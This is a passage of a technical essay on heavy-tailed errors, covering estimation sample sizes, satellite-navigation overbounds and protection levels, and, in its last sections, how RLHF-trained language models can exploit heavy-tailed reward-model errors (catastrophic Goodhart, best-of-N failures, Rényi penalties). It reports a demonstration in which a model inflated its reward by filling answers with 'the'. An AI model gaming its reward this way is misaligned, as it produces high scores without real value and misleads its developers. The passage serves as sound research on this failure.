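and it represents the chance that one enormous disturbance ruins the average. At moderate confidence the exponential term usually decides the sample size, and the tail hardly matters. At high confidence the second term takes over, and the number of steps needed for an error probability δ grows like δ^(−1/(p−1)) instead of ln(1/δ).

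If the disturbances are normal with a standard deviation of 0.2 metres, estimating b to within 0.02 with confidence 1 − δ, where δ = 10⁻⁶, requires about 2,400 steps. Student-t disturbances with the same standard deviation and 3 degrees of freedom, which have finite moments of every order below 3, require about 20,600 steps, and each hundredfold reduction in δ multiplies that number by ten. Catoni's estimator would again need about 2,900 steps in both cases, given a valid upper bound on the variance.

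Persistent disturbances are more harmful than heavy-tailed ones because they break the condition that each disturbance has mean zero given the past. Suppose a = 0.5 and the car has no steering input, but gusts last for several steps, so that successive disturbances have a correlation of 0.5 that halves with each further step. The least-squares estimate of a then converges to 0.8, and a longer run only narrows the error bar around this wrong value. The engineer can find the problem by checking whether successive prediction errors are correlated. Their correlation is only 0.2, because the wrong value of a accounts for part of the gusts' persistence, but 1,000 steps are enough to detect it.

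## Deliberately wide error distributions in navigation safety

A satellite navigation receiver calculates its position from its measured distances to several satellites. Each distance is slightly wrong, because satellite clocks drift, the atmosphere delays the signals and buildings reflect them. An aircraft landing by satellite needs a limit that the resulting position error exceeds with a probability of only 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁹, which is too small to measure directly.

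Engineers call this limit the protection level. The receiver continually recomputes it and compares it with the alert limit, the largest error that is safe for the current manoeuvre. If the protection level exceeds the alert limit, the pilot has to use other instruments. An unnecessarily high protection level therefore makes the system unavailable when it would have been safe, but setting it too low is dangerous.

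To compute protection levels, engineers replace the real error distribution with an overbound, a simpler distribution chosen to be at least as spread out. Blanch, Liu and Walter (2021), in *Gaussian Bounding Improvements and an Analysis of the Bias-Sigma Tradeoff*, give two reasons for wanting a simple one. The channels that carry error information to receivers have little capacity, and a receiver may have to combine up to a hundred error sources. The usual choice is a Gaussian. The vertical position error is a weighted sum of the range errors, with weights S_i that depend on where the satellites are. If each range error has a zero-mean Gaussian overbound with standard deviation σ_i, the vertical protection level is

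K·√(S₁²σ₁² + … + S_n²σ_n²),

where K is about 6.1 for a risk of 10⁻⁹.

### Why covering the tail is not enough

An overbound can have at least as much probability as the real distribution beyond some large error and still understate how often a sum of errors is large, as Rife, Walter and Blanch (2004) explain in *Overbounding SBAS and GBAS Error Distributions with Excess-Mass Functions*. Suppose each of two independent errors is +2 metres 5% of the time, −2 metres 5% of the time and otherwise zero. A model in which both errors are always zero gives the right probability that either one exceeds 3 metres, which is zero. But the sum is 4 metres in one direction or the other 0.5% of the time, and the model gives this a probability of zero. Large position errors can come from several moderate range errors, so the overbound has to cover moderate errors too.

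Bruce DeCleene proposed the first bound that survives addition in 2000. Let F(x) be the probability that the real error is at most x, and F_o(x) the same probability for the overbound. DeCleene requires

- F_o(x) ≥ F(x) wherever F(x) < 1/2
- F_o(x) ≤ F(x) wherever F(x) ≥ 1/2.

An error beyond any given distance from the centre is then at least as likely under the overbound as under the real distribution. The distribution of a sum of independent errors is the convolution of their distributions. DeCleene proved that convolution preserves this property if the real distributions and the overbounds are all symmetric, centred on zero and unimodal (having a single peak).

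The single peak matters because without it, a wider distribution can make a large error look less likely. Suppose one error is +1 or −1 metre and another is +3 or −3 metres, with equal probabilities. Their sum is at least 2 metres half the time. If we replace the first error with one that is +3 or −3 metres, which satisfies both inequalities, the sum is 6, 0 or −6 metres. It is then at least 2 metres only a quarter of the time, because the two errors cancel half the time.

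DeCleene's bound can also handle a hidden condition that changes only the standard deviation of Gaussian errors. A Gaussian overbounds every narrower Gaussian with the same centre, so an engineer who doesn't know the current standard deviation can use the largest possible one. If dirt on a lens can raise the standard deviation of the distance network's errors from 0.5 to at most 1.5 metres, a Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1.5 metres is a valid overbound for any amount of dirt. This also works for sums of errors affected by the same dirt, provided that the errors are independent once the amount of dirt is fixed.

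### Paired and two-step bounds

Real range errors are often lopsided or off-centre. Rife, Pullen and colleagues (2006), in *Paired overbounding for nonideal LAAS and WAAS error distributions*, removed the shape conditions by using two distributions, with

F_L(x) ≥ F(x) ≥ F_R(x) for every x.

The left bound F_L limits negative errors and the right bound F_R limits positive ones. The right bound still holds when errors are added, because replacing each real error with the value at the same quantile of its right bound (a median error becomes the bound's median, for example) makes no error smaller, so the sum can't get smaller either. This is true even if the distributions are asymmetric or have more than one peak.

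The usual pair consists of two Gaussians with the same σ, centred on −b and +b. The offsets add |S₁|b₁ + … + |S_n|b_n to the protection level, without the partial cancellation that occurs among independent random errors.

A Gaussian pair is hard to fit, however. The right bound has to satisfy its inequality even on the far left, where a wide Gaussian has too much probability, so b often has to be large. With a finite sample the inequality is strictly impossible, because no recorded error lies below the smallest one, while a Gaussian always has some probability there. Blanch, Walter and Enge (2019), in *Gaussian Bounds of Sample Distributions for Integrity Analysis*, solve this in two steps:

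1. Find a symmetric distribution with one peak, centred on b, that is a right bound for the data. A small excess factor 1 + ε on the probabilities makes this possible with finite samples.
2. Find the narrowest Gaussian with the same centre that overbounds this intermediate distribution. Both are now symmetric with one peak, so the Gaussian only has to satisfy DeCleene's condition to the right of b.

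They repeat this on the left and keep the larger offset and the larger σ. The excess factors multiply when errors add, so a receiver that combines n errors has to allow for a factor of (1 + ε)ⁿ.

### Where independence enters

All these proofs assume that the errors being added are independent. The *Inside GNSS* article "Can Analytical Techniques Guarantee That GNSS Errors Are Bounded Under Rare Conditions?" calls this assumption "virtually never true" for different satellites, because neighbouring signals pass through similar air and reflect off the same buildings.

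Even a weak correlation can matter at these probabilities. Suppose nine normal errors each contribute a standard deviation of 1 metre to the vertical position. If they are independent, their sum has a standard deviation of 3 metres, and the protection level for a risk of 10⁻⁹ is 18.3 metres. If every pair has a correlation of 0.2, the standard deviation is 4.8 metres, and the true risk of exceeding 18.3 metres is about 1.5 × 10⁻⁴, which is 150,000 times the permitted risk. An engineer can avoid assuming independence by giving each error a ninth of the permitted risk and adding the nine limits. The resulting protection level is valid for any dependence between the errors, but it rises to 58 metres.

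Errors can also persist over time, which matters for a Kalman filter because it combines each new measurement with earlier ones. *Symmetric overbounding of correlated errors* extends overbounding to correlated time series, and *Measurement Error Time-Correlation Modeling for Safety-Critical Navigation* bounds the position error using correlations estimated from samples. Both methods need a model of how the errors are correlated.

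### The cost of a wide Gaussian

Range errors are close to Gaussian for some satellites but not for others. In *Jackknife ARAIM* (2025), most range errors from one Galileo satellite's broadcast orbit and clock data were within 2 metres, but the largest was 26 metres. Navigation engineers call errors heavy-tailed when large values are more common than a Gaussian fitted to the centre of the distribution would predict. This condition is weaker than Wierman's definition.

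A Gaussian overbound has to be wide enough for the large errors, which makes it much too wide for the ordinary ones. *Cauchy-Gaussian Overbound for Heavy-Tailed GNSS Measurement Errors* (Li, Yan and colleagues, 2026) gives a simulated example in which 90% of errors come from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 metre and 10% from one with a standard deviation of 10 metres. The Gaussian overbound has a standard deviation of 8.72 metres, which implies that 57% of errors exceed 5 metres, when only 6% do.

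If the tail is heavy in the strict sense, no Gaussian can cover all of it. In 2004, Rife and colleagues described core bounding, which sets aside a small part of the permitted risk for errors of any size, so that the Gaussian needs to cover the tail only up to some point. But for Student-t errors with 3 degrees of freedom and a permitted risk of 10⁻⁹, setting aside a tenth of that risk still requires a Gaussian with a standard deviation about 230 times the true one.

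Researchers have therefore tried other families:

- Gaussian mixtures combine a narrow and a wide normal distribution. *Principal Gaussian Overbound* fits a mixture to the errors, then widens and shifts its parts until they cover the data. The method assumes that the mean error is zero.
- Stable distributions make the convolution easy, but all of them except the normal have very heavy tails.
- The Gaussian-Pareto bound uses a Gaussian for the centre and an extreme value fit for the tail. Li and colleagues object that it isn't guaranteed to be symmetric with a single peak, so nobody has proved that it survives addition.

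*Jackknife ARAIM* recommends the principal Gaussian overbound for satellites with heavy-tailed errors and an ordinary Gaussian for the rest, since the ordinary one takes less computation.

### A Cauchy core with Gaussian tails

Li and colleagues use a Cauchy distribution for the centre and a Gaussian for the tails, even though the Cauchy has the heavier tails. A Cauchy distribution covers large errors even when its scale is small, so it can stay close to the data in the centre. Far from the centre it becomes much too conservative, and the Gaussian is tighter.

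For symmetric errors, the method has three steps:

1. Find the narrowest Gaussian and the narrowest Cauchy that each overbound the data. In the simulated example, the Cauchy has a scale of only 0.83 metres.
2. At each error size, take whichever bound gives the lower probability of a larger error. The density would jump upwards where the Cauchy gives way to the Gaussian, creating a second peak, so join the two cumulative curves with a straight line that touches both. Here it runs from 12.76 to 22.55 metres.
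3. Use the Cauchy before the line and the Gaussian after it. The result is symmetric with one peak, so DeCleene's theorem applies.

The following probabilities come from the parameters of this example.

| Error larger than | True probability | Gaussian overbound | Cauchy overbound | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 m | 38% | 91% | 44% | 44% |
| 5 m | 6.2% | 57% | 10% | 10% |
| 10 m | 3.2% | 25% | 5.3% | 5.3% |
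| 30 m | 0.027% | 0.058% | 1.8% | 0.058% |
| 50 m | 5.7 × 10⁻⁸ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁸ | 1.1% | 1.0 × 10⁻⁸ |

In the last row, the combined bound is below the true probability. The fitted Gaussian is narrower than the 10-metre component it should cover, so it stops being an overbound at about 37 metres. For a single measurement, its limit at a risk of 10⁻⁹ is 53 metres, but the true probability of a larger error is about ten times that risk. The ordinary Gaussian overbound has the same fault because it uses the same σ.

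Asymmetric errors need a pair of bounds. Using a Cauchy distribution for both works badly, because the right bound's heavy left tail pushes its centre out to 23.9 metres in a similar simulated example. Li and colleagues therefore build the right bound from a Gaussian to the left of its centre and a Cauchy to the right, which brings the centre back to 0.04 metres. They again replace the far Cauchy tail with a Gaussian one. The left bound is the mirror image of the right. Paired bounds may have any shape, so no straight line is necessary here.

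They then compared vertical protection levels at a risk of 10⁻⁹:

| Errors | Compared with | Average reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Symmetric, simulated over 24 hours | Single Gaussian overbound | 15% |
| Asymmetric, one hour in Hong Kong | NavDEN, a discrete bound with flared tails | 21% |
| Asymmetric, one hour in Hong Kong | Two-step Gaussian overbound | 47% |

The Hong Kong result is probably close to a best case, because Li and colleagues deliberately chose satellites low in the sky, where reflections from buildings give heavier tails. In further simulations, the reduction compared with the two-step bound ranged from 6.5% to 24% and was largest when the errors had a narrow centre and rare large values. Li and colleagues also assume that the measurements are independent, but each is a difference that normally involves the same reference satellite, so that satellite's error enters all of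 them. The new bound needs more parameters than a Gaussian, which is a problem for systems that have to broadcast them.

### The tail beyond the data

The Hong Kong sample contains 4,562 errors, so the smallest probability it can show is one in 4,562. At that probability, the Gaussian tail of the right bound is at 11 metres. At 5 × 10⁻¹⁰, half of the permitted risk, the Gaussian tail is at 15.4 metres, but a power law with a tail index of 3 that passed through the same point at 11 metres would be at more than 800 metres. The sample is too small to show which tail is correct, so the low protection level depends on the assumption that the tail is Gaussian.

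No protection level fell below the actual position error during the hour, but even 3,600 independent seconds without a failure would show only that the risk per second is below 0.13%, at 99% confidence. Inside GNSS calls it "very optimistic" to assume that errors remain Gaussian beyond the range of the data. In 2021, Blanch and colleagues stated that their method treats the sample as the true distribution.

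The best justification for using a wide Gaussian is that it doesn't have to cover every error. *Measurement Error Time-Correlation Modeling for Safety-Critical Navigation* describes overbounds as models of fault-free errors that hold 99.999% of the time. Engineers treat the remaining cases as faults, with their own assumed probability, and receivers check for them by testing whether the satellites' measurements agree. This division is reasonable, but it replaces an assumption about the far tail with assumptions about how often faults occur and how many satellites they affect at once.

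### Learned landing systems

Engineers developed these methods for satellite measurements, and their use with neural networks is only beginning. *Learning Context-conditioned Gaussian Overbounds for Convolution-Based Uncertainty Propagation* (Liu, Hou and colleagues, 2026) trains a network to produce a Gaussian overbound that varies with conditions. The errors are still satellite errors, caused by effects such as reflections and atmospheric delays. Training penalizes violations of the overbound at a fixed list of quantiles, and extending the bound between those quantiles requires three further assumptions about the distribution.

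*Protection Levels for Vision-Based Pose Estimation* (Beyer Bruvik, Valentin and colleagues, 2026) is the closest work on a learned position estimator. A network finds known points in a camera image, such as the four corners of a runway, and a solver computes the aircraft's position and orientation from them. The paper derives protection levels for all six position and orientation coordinates, using the fault-checking method of satellite receivers. *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (Valentin, Katz and colleagues, 2025) had already used that method to reject faulty network outputs.

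Beyer Bruvik and colleagues assume that each point's error is normal with the covariance the network outputs, and treat any departure from this as a fault. They don't fit an overbound to the network's errors. *From Keypoints to Predictive Distributions* (2026) gives some support for the normal model, which was substantially better calibrated on runway images than on the paper's other, more varied images. But good calibration at ordinary confidence levels is weak evidence about errors with a probability of 10⁻⁹.

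The fault check is also limited because four corners give eight image coordinates for six unknowns, which leaves only two for checking. If the network mistakes a parallel taxiway for the runway, all four corners may be perfectly consistent with a wrong position. Beyer Bruvik and colleagues acknowledge that without restrictions on the possible faults, the protection level would be infinite. Engineers can often argue that two satellite clocks are unlikely to fail together, but that argument is harder to make for four corners that one network finds in the same image.

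*Certified Vision-based State Estimation for Autonomous Landing Systems using Reachability Analysis* (Santa Cruz and Shoukry, 2023) avoids error distributions by using the camera's geometry to design networks with certified limits on the position error. These limits hold only when the geometric model describes the real images, so rain on the lens could invalidate them.

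## Optimizing a learned reward whose errors are heavy-tailed

Training a language model on an imperfect reward raises the probability of the answers whose rewards are most inflated by error. The far tail of the error distribution can therefore matter even if the original model would almost never produce those answers. By contrast, a satellite error with probability 10⁻⁹ stays that rare because the receiver does nothing to make it more likely.

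Developers often train language models by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare a model's answers, a second network (the reward model) learns to predict their judgments, and the developer trains the language model to score well on it. To limit the harm from errors in the reward, the developer subtracts a penalty for moving away from the starting model and maximizes

average reward − β·KL(P‖Q).

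Here Q is the starting model's distribution over answers, P is the trained model's, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The KL divergence is the average of ln(P(x)/Q(x)) over answers x drawn from P. It is zero when P and Q are identical and large when the trained model often gives answers the starting model almost never gives.

The safety argument is that the reward model should be accurate for answers like those it learned from, so a language model that stays close to its starting behaviour can't exploit errors elsewhere. In practice the penalty does help. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) reports that, with an ordinary reward model, training with the penalty gave much better results than training without it. But *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that the argument fails if the errors are heavy-tailed. The paper writes the learned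 reward as U = V + X, where V is an answer's true value and X is the error.

### A huge reward for a tiny penalty

Suppose training moves a small probability ε onto answers whose error X exceeds t, and the starting model gives such answers with a much smaller probability q = P(X > t). The KL divergence is then about ε·ln(ε/q), and the average error rises by at least about εt. Because the divergence grows only logarithmically as q shrinks, the KL penalty is only slightly larger for very rare answers than for moderately rare ones.

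| Tail of the error, P(X > t) | t | ε | KL divergence | Gain in average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| t⁻² | 10⁶ | 0.001 | 0.02 | 1,000 |
| t⁻² | 10⁹ | 10⁻⁶ | 0.00003 | 1,000 |
| e⁻ᵗ | 27.6 | 0.001 | 0.02 | 0.03 |

With the exponential tail, a policy that spread the change over all answers would do better, but it would still gain only about 0.2 for the same KL divergence.

For the general result, let ε = c/t for some constant c. The gain is then at least about c, however large t is. The KL divergence is at most about (c/t)·ln(1/q), which goes to zero as t grows if ln(1/q) grows more slowly than t. By definition, this is true of every heavy-tailed distribution.

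Kwa and colleagues prove that if the reward is heavy-tailed under the starting model and has a finite mean, some policy has an average reward above any chosen level and a KL divergence from that model below any chosen limit. This doesn't require the error to be independent of the true value. If the true value is light-tailed, a policy with a KL divergence close to zero has nearly the same average true value as the starting model. The average reward can therefore grow without limit while the true value doesn't improve, which they call catastrophic Goodhart. Increasing the penalty weight β doesn't prevent this, because the penalized objective has no finite maximum for any β.

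The theorem shows that such policies exist, but training may not find them. In the first row of the table, the starting model gives the necessary answers once in 10¹² attempts. Training is more likely to reach extreme errors if it can approach them gradually. Kwa and colleagues demonstrated this with a small language model by adding a heavy-tailed bonus that depended on how often an answer contained the word "the". The training program adjusted the penalty to keep the KL divergence near 0.5. The model first wrote reasonable text with a few extra uses of "the", then filled its answers with the word, and the reward rose above 10⁹. Kwa and colleagues had chosen the bonus to cause this, and note that capping the reward would have prevented it.

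### When light tails are enough

The policy that maximizes the penalized reward multiplies the starting probability of each answer by a factor proportional to e^(U/β), which equals e^(V/β)·e^(X/β). If V and X are independent, the second factor doesn't affect the distribution of V, so the true value improves exactly as much as if the developer had trained on V itself with the same β. If both are also normal, the average of V rises by σ_V²/β and the average of X by σ_X²/β. When V has twice the standard deviation of X, four-fifths of the gain in reward comes from V.

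Kwa and colleagues state that the average true value grows without limit as β goes to zero if V is unbounded, V and X are light-tailed, and U has a continuous distribution. Their discussion adds that V and X must be independent. But the result also requires tails that shrink faster than every exponential, as normal tails do. If X is exponential with mean 1 and V is exponential with mean 0.5, the average reward becomes infinite as β falls to 1, while the average of V rises only to 1.

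They also consider a simpler kind of optimization, which accepts only answers with a reward above t and then raises t. If X and V are independent, two results hold:

- The average true value grows without limit if V is unbounded with a finite mean and P(X > t + 1)/P(X > t) goes to zero.
- The average true value returns to its starting level if V has a finite mean, X is subexponential, and the tail of V is lighter than that of X by a factor of t^p for some p above 1. Subexponential means that the sum of two independent copies of X exceeds a high threshold about twice as often as a single copy does.

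The assumption that error is independent of true value is hard to defend for real reward models. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023) found that optimizing a learned reward too hard lowers the true value. Kwa and colleagues observed light tails in the reward models they tested, so they suggest that dependence between error and true value explains the decline.

### Measuring the tails of reward models

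Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, one based on Pythia 1.4B and the other called Starling 7B-alpha. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each, and used Starling to score 16,000 texts written by the chat model Llama 2 7B. The Pythia scores and the Starling scores for Llama's texts looked roughly normal, but Starling's scores for random tokens had a heavier tail than a normal distribution. For those scores, the Hill estimator, which uses the largest values to estimate 1/α, where α is the tail index, gave about 0.20 over part of its range. A stable value of 0.20 would mean a tail index of 5, but the estimator also gives positive values for light-tailed data, and Kwa and colleagues considered the result ambiguous.

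Random sampling rarely reaches the far tail, so they also used a search algorithm to find token sequences with high Starling scores. Producing the best sequence 1% of the time would require a KL divergence of 13.35 but raise the average reward by less than 0.03. With the same KL divergence, a policy could instead always give answers from the highest-scoring 1 in 630,000 of Llama's ordinary answers.

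These results make an extremely heavy tail less plausible, but they don't rule out a damaging error. Suppose the starting model gives a certain bad answer with probability 10⁻⁹. A sample of 16,000 texts would almost certainly miss it. Giving this answer 1% of the time would require a KL divergence of only about 0.15 from the starting model. If the other rewards are normal with standard deviation σ, a KL divergence of d can raise their average by at most σ√(2d), which is 0.55σ here. Giving the bad answer 1% of the time therefore raises the average reward more only if that answer scores more than 55σ above average. A weaker KL penalty lowers this threshold. If the penalty is weak enough to allow a KL divergence of 21, the model can give the bad answer every time, and a score of about 6.5σ above average is enough.

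Kwa and colleagues note that their search could cover only a tiny fraction of the more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible token sequences. They also measured the reward U, not its error X. U could be light-tailed even if X is heavy-tailed, because another heavy-tailed part of U could cancel X, although they consider this unlikely.

### Goodhart's law and the tail of the error

The name "catastrophic Goodhart" refers to Goodhart's law, usually worded as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, show that how badly a measure fails depends on the tails of both the goal and the error. They select the options that score highest on the measure and make the selection ever stricter. For independent errors, they find:

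| Goal | Error | Effect of ever stricter selection |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform between 0 and 1 | Exponential | The goal improves, then stays level |
| Normal | Normal | The goal keeps improving |
| Uniform between 0 and 1 | Power law | The goal improves, then falls back to its original average |
| Power law | Power law with a lighter tail | The measure becomes an excellent guide to the goal |
| Power law | Power law with a heavier tail | The measure becomes negatively correlated with the goal |

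A high overall correlation gives little protection against a power-law error. El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest that even when the measure and the goal have a correlation of 0.99, selecting less than the top 14% can be counterproductive. In a toy simulation, they drew 100,000 versions of a recommendation algorithm and scored them with a measure that underestimated how addictive the content was but still had a correlation of 0.8 with the true goal. The version with the best measured score, 61,099, had a true score of 986, while the best true score available was 56,539.

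They also construct a worst case in which the error depends on the goal. The error has mean zero and the same variance at every goal value, but its tail is heavier where the goal value is lower. As selection becomes stricter, the average goal value falls without limit, even though checking the error's mean and variance at each goal value would reveal no problem.

Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, examine two other kinds of dependence. In the first, the goal G and the error are jointly normal, with variances a and b and covariance c. Among options that score above a high threshold m, the average goal is approximately

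m·(a + c)/(a + b + 2c).

They assume that a is larger than b, which guarantees that the average goal grows with m. Without that condition, light tails don't guarantee this growth. With a = 1, b = 4 and c = −1.5, the average goal falls by a quarter of a point for each point added to m. Ordinary testing would reveal this problem, because the measure and the goal are negatively correlated from the start.

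In Majka and El-Mhamdi's second case, the goal is exponential with mean 1, and large power-law errors occur mainly when the goal is close to zero. Because of this dependence, strict selection drives the average goal to zero. The weight of the error's tail hardly matters at a given degree of selection. Majka and El-Mhamdi's formulas imply that among the top one in a thousand options, the average goal is about 0.001 whatever the tail index. They conclude that a lighter tail makes the goal fall faster, which is true at a given high threshold, but fewer options pass that threshold when the tail is lighter.

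If developers can check the true value of highly rated answers, then a commenter on Kwa and colleagues' forum post, *catastrophic goodhart in rl with kl penalty*, was too pessimistic in concluding that "we can predict effectively nothing without independence".

### Choosing the best of many answers

Such checks are easiest for best-of-N sampling, which generates N answers and returns the one with the highest reward. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Whether or Where?* that the result depends only on how the reward model ranks the answers. Squeezing heavy-tailed rewards into a narrow range without reordering them therefore doesn't change which answer is returned, although it can prevent the problem in KL-penalized training.

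One analysis of best-of-N selection assumes a bounded true value and independent errors. As N grows, the true value of the chosen answer approaches its maximum if the errors are normal, levels off if they have exponential tails, and returns to the average if they are heavy-tailed. If the errors are normal but their variance depends on the true value, the chosen answer's true value instead approaches the value at which the variance is largest. Best-of-N can therefore do worse than choosing at random when bad answers have the noisiest scores. In one simulation where performance declined, the reward model still ranked pairs of answers correctly 83% of the time.

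Yano and Ishibashi (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, reach a similar conclusion by comparing the scores of correct and incorrect answers. Suppose half of all answers are correct, and scores are normally distributed, with mean 1 and standard deviation 1 for correct answers and mean 0 and standard deviation 1.5 for incorrect ones. Correct answers are more common among scores above 2, but among scores above 6 there are about 110 incorrect answers for each correct one.

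Gui and colleagues then tested 13 learned reward models on five tasks with checkable answers, using 32 answers per question. In 6 of the 65 model-task combinations, all six on programming tasks, the top eighth of answers by score were correct less often than average. With the reward model Starling-7B, choosing the highest-scoring of 32 programs lowered the share that were correct by 16.5 percentage points.

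Gui and colleagues also tried to predict where limiting N would help on held-out data. They scored each predictor by the probability that it assigns a higher risk to a case that benefits than to one that doesn't, so guessing would score 0.5. The correctness of the top-ranked answers scored 0.983, and the reward model's overall ranking accuracy scored 0.972. The spread of the scores' upper tail, which can be measured without checking any answers, scored only 0.355. This is further reason to doubt that the shape of a reward distribution can show whether a reward model is safe to optimize. *Best-of-Tails* (2026) proposes a more refined method that adjusts the selection for each prompt using an estimate of its reward tail, but Gui and colleagues lacked the data to compare it with their own.

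Even checked answers support conclusions only for values of N up to the number of answers available. A flaw confined to the top 0.1% of scores has little effect at N = 32 but can dominate at N = 10,000. Gui and colleagues prove that no finite set of answers can guarantee that improvement continues when N exceeds the size of the set.

### Penalties that charge more for rare answers

A different penalty can close the loophole in the KL divergence. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, use the Rényi divergence of order α,

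ln(average of (P/Q)^α under Q)/(α − 1),

where α is above 1 and is unrelated to the tail index. It approaches the KL divergence as α approaches 1. At α = 2, moving probability 0.001 onto answers that originally had probability 10⁻¹² costs 13.8 instead of 0.02.

Zhang and colleagues prove that a fixed limit on this divergence also limits the gain in average reward if the probability of a reward beyond t shrinks at least as fast as exp(−(t/K)^θ) for some positive K and θ. This condition allows many heavy tails but not power laws. At α = 2, a finite variance is enough, because by the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality a divergence of d can raise the average error by at most σ·√(e^d − 1), where σ is the error's standard deviation under the starting model. As with other bounds that use σ, the developer needs outside information to know σ.

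Zhang and colleagues made the rewards in their experiments heavy-tailed by raising the scores to powers of up to 10 while preserving their signs. Training with the KL penalty became unstable, while higher-order Rényi penalties kept the training reward more in line with the scores of a stronger reward model. They note that common open reward models look roughly light-tailed on familiar prompts, so the experiments show how the penalties respond to heavy tails but aren't evidence that real reward models have them. The guarantee also covers only the learned reward. If bad answers tend to receive the largest errors, a policy can stay within the limit and still have a lower true value than the starting model.
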